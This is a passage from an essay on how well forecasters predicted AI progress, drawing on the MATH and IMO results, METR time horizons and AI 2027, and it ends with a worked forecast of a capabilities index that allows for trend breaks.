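per bet. They would have needed about 20 independent bets of this kind to shift the odds by a factor of two on average, and nearly 70 to shift them by a factor of ten.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had both thought a gold medal unlikely. Soon after they published their bet, one trader pushed the play-money market on it down from 58% to 40%. Even 40% was two and a half times Yudkowsky's probability, so by the same scoring the market's forecast beat his by more than his beat Christiano's. But the market was new and had few traders, and the Metaculus forecast for the original challenge had been about 8%.

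Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That change implies that the medal was a little over twice as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it was not. But he did not think the bet tested trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate when they made it. By July 2024 there was some data, since AlphaProof and DeepMind's geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had together finished one point short of gold. A forecaster who waited until then would have had good reason to expect a gold medal the following year.

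### The jump in MATH

A contest that began in August 2021 tested many more forecasters. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Besides MATH, they covered MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams up to professional level, a test of recognising actions in videos, and a test of recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model. The first results came in a year later:

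| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both above the forecasters' 90% intervals, but progress on altered images was slower than they expected.

Neither the small prizes, which averaged about $20 per person for each question, nor Hypermind's software, which limited how uncertain a forecast could be, explains the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, around $2,500 for a forecast without those limits. The score that models reached in 2022 was near the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt himself had been astonished when the Hypermind forecasters predicted 52% by 2025.

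A plain extrapolation would have failed too. The creators of MATH had reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, from 5.4% for a version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% for one with 1.5 billion. Google's Minerva, which set the 2022 record, had 540 billion. Extending the line gives

6.9 + 1.5 × log(540/1.5) / log(15) ≈ 10%,

and fitting an S-curve instead gives about 12%. Christiano had said he would start from model size in forecasting MATH, although he would also have allowed for hard problems whose scores stay flat for a while and then rise. Minerva did better mainly because Google trained it further on mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common of many answers. None of that was visible in the scores of GPT-2.

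Google published Minerva's result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited until July, the forecasters would have overestimated progress rather than underestimated it. Their predictions for later years are a better measure of how early the jump came. They expected 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so Minerva's score arrived about three years ahead of their forecast.

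Someone who then assumed that the MATH score would rise by the same amount over the next year would have predicted 94%, but the result in June 2023 was 69.6%. Simple extrapolation would therefore have predicted far less progress than occurred in the first year and far more than occurred in the second.

Steinhardt did better by thinking about causes. For *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, he and his research group spent an hour listing ways models might improve and estimating how much each would add. He graded the result in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The true score was at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. Metaculus did about as well or a little better. The Hypermind forecasters were reasonable on MATH but again far too low on MMLU.

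He also checked whether his reasoning had been correct. Most of the improvements on his list had happened, but he had forgotten that larger models usually learn from more data as well, and had missed that a new record-holder might be worse in some respects. For example, OpenAI had trained the 2023 system on 1.5 billion words or word fragments of mathematics, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. His forecast was good partly because mistakes in opposite directions offset each other. Two benchmarks are also too few to show that the method will keep working.

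### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters made predictions and then tried to persuade each other. In the first round, the superforecasters put only a 5% chance on a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Minerva reached 50% around the time they answered, and many of them evidently didn't know. They raised their forecasts in the final round. The experts' median for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's.

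Before the 2024 results were in, Steinhardt compared the final forecasts with Metaculus's newer ones. A well-calibrated forecaster should expect a result above the 95th percentile only 5% of the time. Metaculus thought such results much likelier:

| Chance of a 2024 score above the group's 95th percentile | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |

This compares forecasts with another forecast, so it is only indirect evidence, but the institute reached a similar conclusion in 2025 when it scored the tournament against real results. Superforecasters had given probabilities of 9% and 7% to the actual results on MATH and MMLU, while experts had given 21% and 25%. For an IMO gold medal by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3%, experts gave 8.6%, and Yudkowsky gave 16%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. He had said he would normally defer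 to superforecasters until the final phase of AI, but he was right not to defer to them on this question.

The superforecasters' usual methods work well in politics and economics, where most things change slowly. In AI, those cautious methods led them to predict slower progress than occurred on most of the questions graded so far. Experts knew more about recent results, but that advantage may partly reflect which experts took part. Steinhardt noted that researchers who register a forecast are probably more accurate than those who offer a casual opinion.

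At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast that year's progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track the worldview of *AI 2027*, in which automated research makes AI's abilities surge. At least one participant was far more surprised by revenue than by abilities. He expected AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $17 billion, but the organisers' final figure was $30.5 billion. Their starting figure of $4.5 billion may have been too low, as another estimate put revenue at the end of 2024 at $6.4 billion. Growth from $6.4 billion at the rate he predicted would have reached $24 billion, so about half of his error may have come from the starting figure.

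### AI 2027 and Schrittwieser

The AI Futures Project graded the 2025 portion of *AI 2027* in early 2026. It found that measured progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario had AI agents solving 85% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025, but the best model that August solved 74.5%.

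METR's time horizons allow a comparison with simpler methods. The scenario's forecasters started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which METR had measured for a model released in February 2025. Nine months later, the curves they considered and METR's original seven-month trend gave:

| Curve | 80% horizon in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 37 minutes |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 60 minutes |
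| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% faster | 65 minutes |
| Best horizon METR measured | 32 minutes |

The slowest line came closest to the actual growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete reliably. Over the same months, the 50% horizon, which is the length of tasks that AI completes half the time, rose from about one hour to nearly five. That is 2.3 doublings, slightly more than the 2.1 on the accelerating curve. *AI 2027* therefore looks too fast for reliable performance but about right for a 50% success rate.

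The scenario placed the arrival of a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the coder would arrive about 35 months after publication, in early 2028. That would be a modest error for such a bold forecast. But the scenario's authors graded it themselves, and its most important claims, about what happens once AI automates AI research, concern later years.

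Schrittwieser's forecasts of September 2025 relied on plain extrapolation. He expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. GPT-5, released that August, had a 50% horizon of 138 minutes on METR's tasks at the time, so reaching eight hours required 1.8 doublings. At METR's doubling times for three different starting years, that gives:

| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Eight hours reached |
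|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | Late July 2026 |
| 2023 | 165 days | End of May 2026 |
| 2024 | 109 days | Mid-February 2026 |

Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon passed eight hours that February on METR's central estimate, and within a few months Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours made the result much more secure. Schrittwieser's forecast was right, and perhaps a little cautious. The steepest trend line was the most accurate. The result came early partly because METR had switched to new tasks, which lengthened the measured horizons. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to almost the same data would have ruled out the result.

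He did not say how often the models had to succeed. If a model succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, METR's original ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons implies that it succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about three hours. An employer who needed dependable work would therefore not have considered the forecast fulfilled.

He forecast that at least one model would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did at least as well as professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval, the test he had cited. By that measure, his forecast came true a year early. But GDPval assignments are self-contained and come with the necessary documents, whereas much professional work consists of working out what needs to be done.

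### Selection and the direction of errors

People are more likely to hear about forecasts that came true than about those that failed. Suppose 100 people each make a prediction with a 10% chance of success, and ten turn out to be right, as expected. If eight of those ten publicise their predictions but only nine of the other 90 do, nearly half of the predictions the public hears about will be correct. Schrittwieser's essay would probably have attracted less attention in 2026 if progress had stalled that winter, and so would many other optimistic straight-line extrapolations.

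Steinhardt's contest and the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament are less exposed to this problem, because the organisers chose the questions and collected everyone's answers before the results came in. They provide the clearest evidence that forecasters expected too little progress, so publicity for lucky optimists can't explain that finding. The choice of questions still matters. MATH became famous partly because the results on it surprised people. An analysis of earlier AI questions on Metaculus found weak evidence that forecasters had expected slightly more progress than occurred.

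Hypermind's forecasters, Samotsvety and the superforecasters all failed to predict the same jump in mathematics performance from Minerva, so their errors are closer to one piece of evidence than three. The IMO result is better evidence that the problem was general, because it came three years later and from different systems.

Over one to four years, forecasters mostly underestimated AI on exams, mathematics and revenue. They were more often too optimistic about robustness and reliability, as with the altered images and the 80% horizons of 2025. Extrapolating a trend worked well over a year or less when AI could already do part of the task and researchers had several measurements, as with the time horizon. Extrapolation was almost useless on MATH, where scores were close to zero and the next advance came from a new way of training and using the model. Yudkowsky had expected such breaks from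 trend but never named one in advance, and his only graded forecast gave the outcome that occurred less than a one-in-six chance.

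## How to forecast when trends may break

Forecasters who accept that AI's trends may break still have to give figures for next year and for five years from now. The different views lead to different methods, though one forecast can combine parts of each.

### What each view recommends

Gradualists would take the measure with the longest reliable record, check that many people are working to improve it, extend its trend line, and adjust the slope for expected changes in effort. They would lower the slope if research spending is about to grow more slowly and raise it if a large laboratory is moving into a neglected area. This method produces a number that others can check, except on tasks where every system still scores zero.

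In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, Soares and Yudkowsky separate easy predictions from hard ones, such as when a training run of a given size will happen and what will follow. They make only a few predictions, which they think are easy, and say that being right about those would not qualify them to predict anything else. Similarly, an engineer may know that a rusting bridge will fail if nobody repairs it, without knowing the year. But nobody can score a forecast that has no date, and a government setting next year's budget acts on some probability whether or not it states one.

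Forecasters can judge when a trend may break by modelling what drives it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* provides figures for several drivers of AI training. At current growth rates, the largest training runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power by 2030, and American construction can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. Chip makers could supply enough chips for a run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's, while the current trend requires a run only 10,000 times the size. Funding is less certain. The largest runs already cost about $500 million, the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and companies may cut back if revenue disappoints. Forecasters looking ahead to 2030 should therefore watch AI companies' revenue and borrowing more closely than their power supply. But this method leaves out causes nobody has thought of, such as the arrival of reasoning models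 in 2024.

### The RAND review

In April 2026 the American research organisation RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the whole field that compares five sources of evidence about when AGI will arrive. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

| Source of evidence | What it suggests | Main weakness |
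|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | Even odds by 2047 of AI that outperforms people at every task | Answers depend heavily on wording |
| Forecasting platforms and markets | AGI in about 2033, on Metaculus | Questions need narrow definitions, and payoffs are far away |
| Models based on computing power | Mostly the 2030s, after updates | Small changes in assumptions can move the date by decades |
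| Extended trends | Week-long tasks by the late 2020s, or sooner at the recent pace | Cannot foresee breaks, and developers may train for the test |
| Investment by technology firms | Over $300 billion a year spent in the expectation of large returns | Firms also spend because their rivals do |

Wording greatly affects the answers. When the same survey asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median answer was 2116, 69 years later. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, since it has not arrived. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions in which experts' dates looked no different from non-experts'. Sarma and colleagues also found that small teams had built the most influential models, and that outsiders had rarely tried to reproduce the results.

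They rate the growth of computing power, the scale of investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as the most robust signals. They rate scaling laws as middling, and specific dates and economic forecasts as weak. The ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts.

The high rating for the shift in dates is doubtful. Sarma and colleagues treat surveys, markets and models as independent methods that agree, but the people behind all three watch the same new AI systems and read one another's forecasts. Their forecasts would probably have moved together even if they were overreacting. The high rating for investment has a similar problem, which the review acknowledges. The companies that spend the most also make some of the boldest predictions, so their spending and their forecasts do not confirm each other.

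The recommendations do not depend on those ratings. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider, and to ask how a forecast would change under different policies. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular law would lower that chance. For forecasters, they recommend tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, independent attempts to break the main models, tests that change faster than developers can train for them, and close tracking of how much AI research AI systems do. They admit that if AGI arrives within a few years, most of this work will come too late to help.

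### How wide the range is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not choose a single path to 2030. It uses four scenarios that Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, developed for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries:

| Progress after 2025 | AI in 2030 | Past example |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
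| Slows | A useful assistant that can work with a computer | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Continues | Completes many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law |
| Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The experts consider all four scenarios plausible and disagree on which is most likely. Progress in 2026 has made a stall straight after 2025 much less likely, though one could still begin later. Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published five scenarios in June 2026, and Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that they also range from a slowdown to a take-off. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes them as tools for testing policy, not predictions. A planner can test a policy against every scenario without knowing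 the odds, but needs the odds to decide how much to spend preparing for each.

The Safety Report gives odds for one kind of acceleration. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

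It also shows why a forecast needs a fixed starting date. In one place it says that training computation could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another about 3,000-fold. Both figures fit growth of five times a year, but they differ because the first covers three years (5³ = 125) and the second covers five (5⁵ = 3,125).

### Combining forecasts

A forecaster with several reasonable forecasts can average them. If two unbiased forecasts each have a typical error of σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average has a typical error of

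σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2).

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts cuts the error by 29% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. AI forecasters often make the same mistakes, as they did about the MATH benchmark, so polling more of them may help less than it seems.

A simple average of forecasts has repeatedly matched or beaten more sophisticated schemes, even though better forecasters should in theory get more weight. Researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle. One explanation, described in the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), is that weights based on forecasters' past performance contain estimation errors. This matters especially in AI, where most forecasters have only a handful of graded predictions.

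Qian, Rolling and colleagues argue in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) that the best method also depends on the purpose. Averaging suits a forecaster who combines predictions to do better than any one of them. At other times, one candidate is right but nobody yet knows which, and the aim is to do about as well as the best. The dispute over breaks is closer to the second case. If one forecaster expects an index to gain 40 points and another expects it to stop rising, the average is a gain of 20, which neither expects. It is better to keep both outcomes and give each a probability.

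### One forecast from start to finish

Suppose that in September 2026 a forecaster wants to know how capable the best AI will be in three years and in five. Time horizons are easy to interpret, but METR already struggles to measure the longest ones, so the forecaster chooses the Epoch Capabilities Index. The written forecast will predict the highest score that Epoch AI lists for any publicly released model on 3 September 2029 and on 3 September 2031, using the index's current scale. The starting score is GPT-6 Astra's 167. Because only public releases count, a company that withholds its best model would lower the result even if research had not slowed.

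The next step is to fit more than one curve:

| Curve | Gain in 3 years | Gain in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line since December 2021, about 12 points a year | 36 | 60 |
| Straight line since September 2024, 14 points a year | 42 | 70 |
| Curve that steepens throughout | 59 | 109 |

In the steepening curve, the yearly gain, which rose from 8.3 to 14 points between the two parts of the record, keeps rising at the same rate. The record-setting models of 2026 stayed close to a straight line, so the forecaster leaves this curve out of the average and treats an acceleration as a possible break. The two straight lines average 13 points a year, which gives 206 in 2029 and 232 in 2031.

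Yearly gains have ranged from about 8 to 15 points, so the forecaster uses 3 points as their typical deviation from the average. Farmer and Lafond's error formula, corrected for having only about five years of data, gives a typical error of about 9 points after three years and 13 after five. If the trend holds, the 90% intervals are 191 to 221 after three years and 211 to 253 after five.

The forecaster now adds a 10% chance each year that the trend breaks. It survives three years with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and five years with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. For any score x in 2029,

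P(below x) = 0.73 × P(below x if the trend holds) + 0.27 × P(below x if it breaks).

To complete the formula, the forecaster has to say what a break looks like. Suppose that it may come at any time and is equally likely to go either way. After a downward break the index stops rising, and after an upward break it gains 26 points a year instead of 13. The third row for each year shows what happens if every break is downward:

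| Forecast | Lowest 5% are below | Median | Highest 5% are above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029, no breaks | 191 | 206 | 221 |
| 2029, breaks either way | 180 | 206 | 232 |
| 2029, downward breaks only | 172 | 203 | 220 |
| 2031, no breaks | 211 | 232 | 253 |
| 2031, breaks either way | 179 | 232 | 285 |
| 2031, downward breaks only | 170 | 223 | 250 |

Breaks that can go either way balance out, so they don't change the median. Even if every break is downward, the median for 2029 drops by only 3 points, or about three months of progress. Breaks change the tails far more. The chance that the index is still below 190 in 2029 is 4% without breaks, 11% with breaks either way and 19% with only downward breaks. The chance that it is below 170 in 2031, which would mean almost no progress in five years, rises from about one in a million without breaks to one in 40 with breaks either way.

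Only the starting score and the fitted slopes come directly from measurements. The typical deviation of 3 points is a rough estimate. The equal weights for the two lines, the decision to leave out the third curve, the 10% yearly chance of a break and the description of a break are judgements. The index changed pace once in its first five years, which might suggest a yearly chance closer to 20%. At that rate, the trend would have a 0.51 probability of lasting three years and a 0.33 probability of lasting five. On the forecaster's assumptions, the chance of an upward break by 2029 is about 14%. This is between the superforecasters' 8% and the specialists' 20%, although the question those two groups answered described a tripling of the pace instead of a doubling.

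If a trend has a 10% chance of breaking each year, it is more likely than not to have broken after about six and a half years. A forecast that reaches much further is mainly a forecast of what happens after a break, so the fitted line contributes little to it.

### How much warning to count on

Gradualists expect years of warning. Sarma and colleagues describe an opposing view, in which most of the acceleration could happen inside a laboratory within weeks or months, before outsiders notice. Others expect bottlenecks to leave a decade or more between AI that can do all AI research and AI that far surpasses people.

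Forecasters who model the causes of a trend will get more warning of some changes than others. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, so if construction drops, they can see a chip shortage coming well in advance. But investors can withdraw in weeks, and a new training method may become public only when a company releases the model that uses it.

Planners can't use all of the warning they get:

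usable warning = time from first sign to event − delay in noticing − time needed to respond.

Suppose the first sign comes 18 months before the event and the response takes 9 months. With a yearly review, officials may notice the sign 12 months late and finish responding 3 months after the event. With a review every three months, they would finish at least 6 months before it. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by the Safety Report's chair and lead writers (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl), explains that they had to publish an update before the next edition because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

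Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider long timelines if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic reports the share of research that Claude leads, which is a weaker standard than automation. If that share rises as much in the six months after August 2026 as in the six months before, it will reach about half by February 2027. An official who checked only each February would then see it rise from almost zero one year to about half the next.

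The worked forecast can also help detect a break. If the trend holds, the index should be at about 180 in September 2027, with a 90% interval from 172 to 188. A score below 172 would raise the probability of a downward break during the year from 5% to about a third. That would be a good reason to check chip orders, power contracts and investment, which may show whether the slowdown will last, but not enough reason to abandon a plan. A score above 188 would be a good reason to check how much research AI is doing.

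A company that borrows to build data centres might lose $1 billion if AI makes almost no progress by 2031. Insurance that covers this loss for $10 million is worth buying, on average, if the chance of the loss is greater than 1%, which is the cost of the insurance divided by the loss. The plain trend line makes the insurance look worthless, but the forecast that allows for breaks in either direction puts the chance at about 2.6%.

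Sarma and colleagues warn against trip wires that set off a response automatically, because people can't specify thresholds well in advance and AI has already passed several remarkable ones without much change in policy. They prefer signals that start a reassessment. But officials who haven't committed to any response can explain away each signal as it arrives. A compromise is to commit in advance to small, reversible steps, such as delaying the next loan or testing a model before staff use it widely, and to leave the larger decisions open.

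None of these signals would help if Yudkowsky is right and AI can cross a threshold from ordinary progress to overwhelming power while every index is still on trend. Protection against that has to be in place before any signal appears, and whether it is worth the investment depends on how likely one thinks such a threshold is, which can't be estimated from the index.
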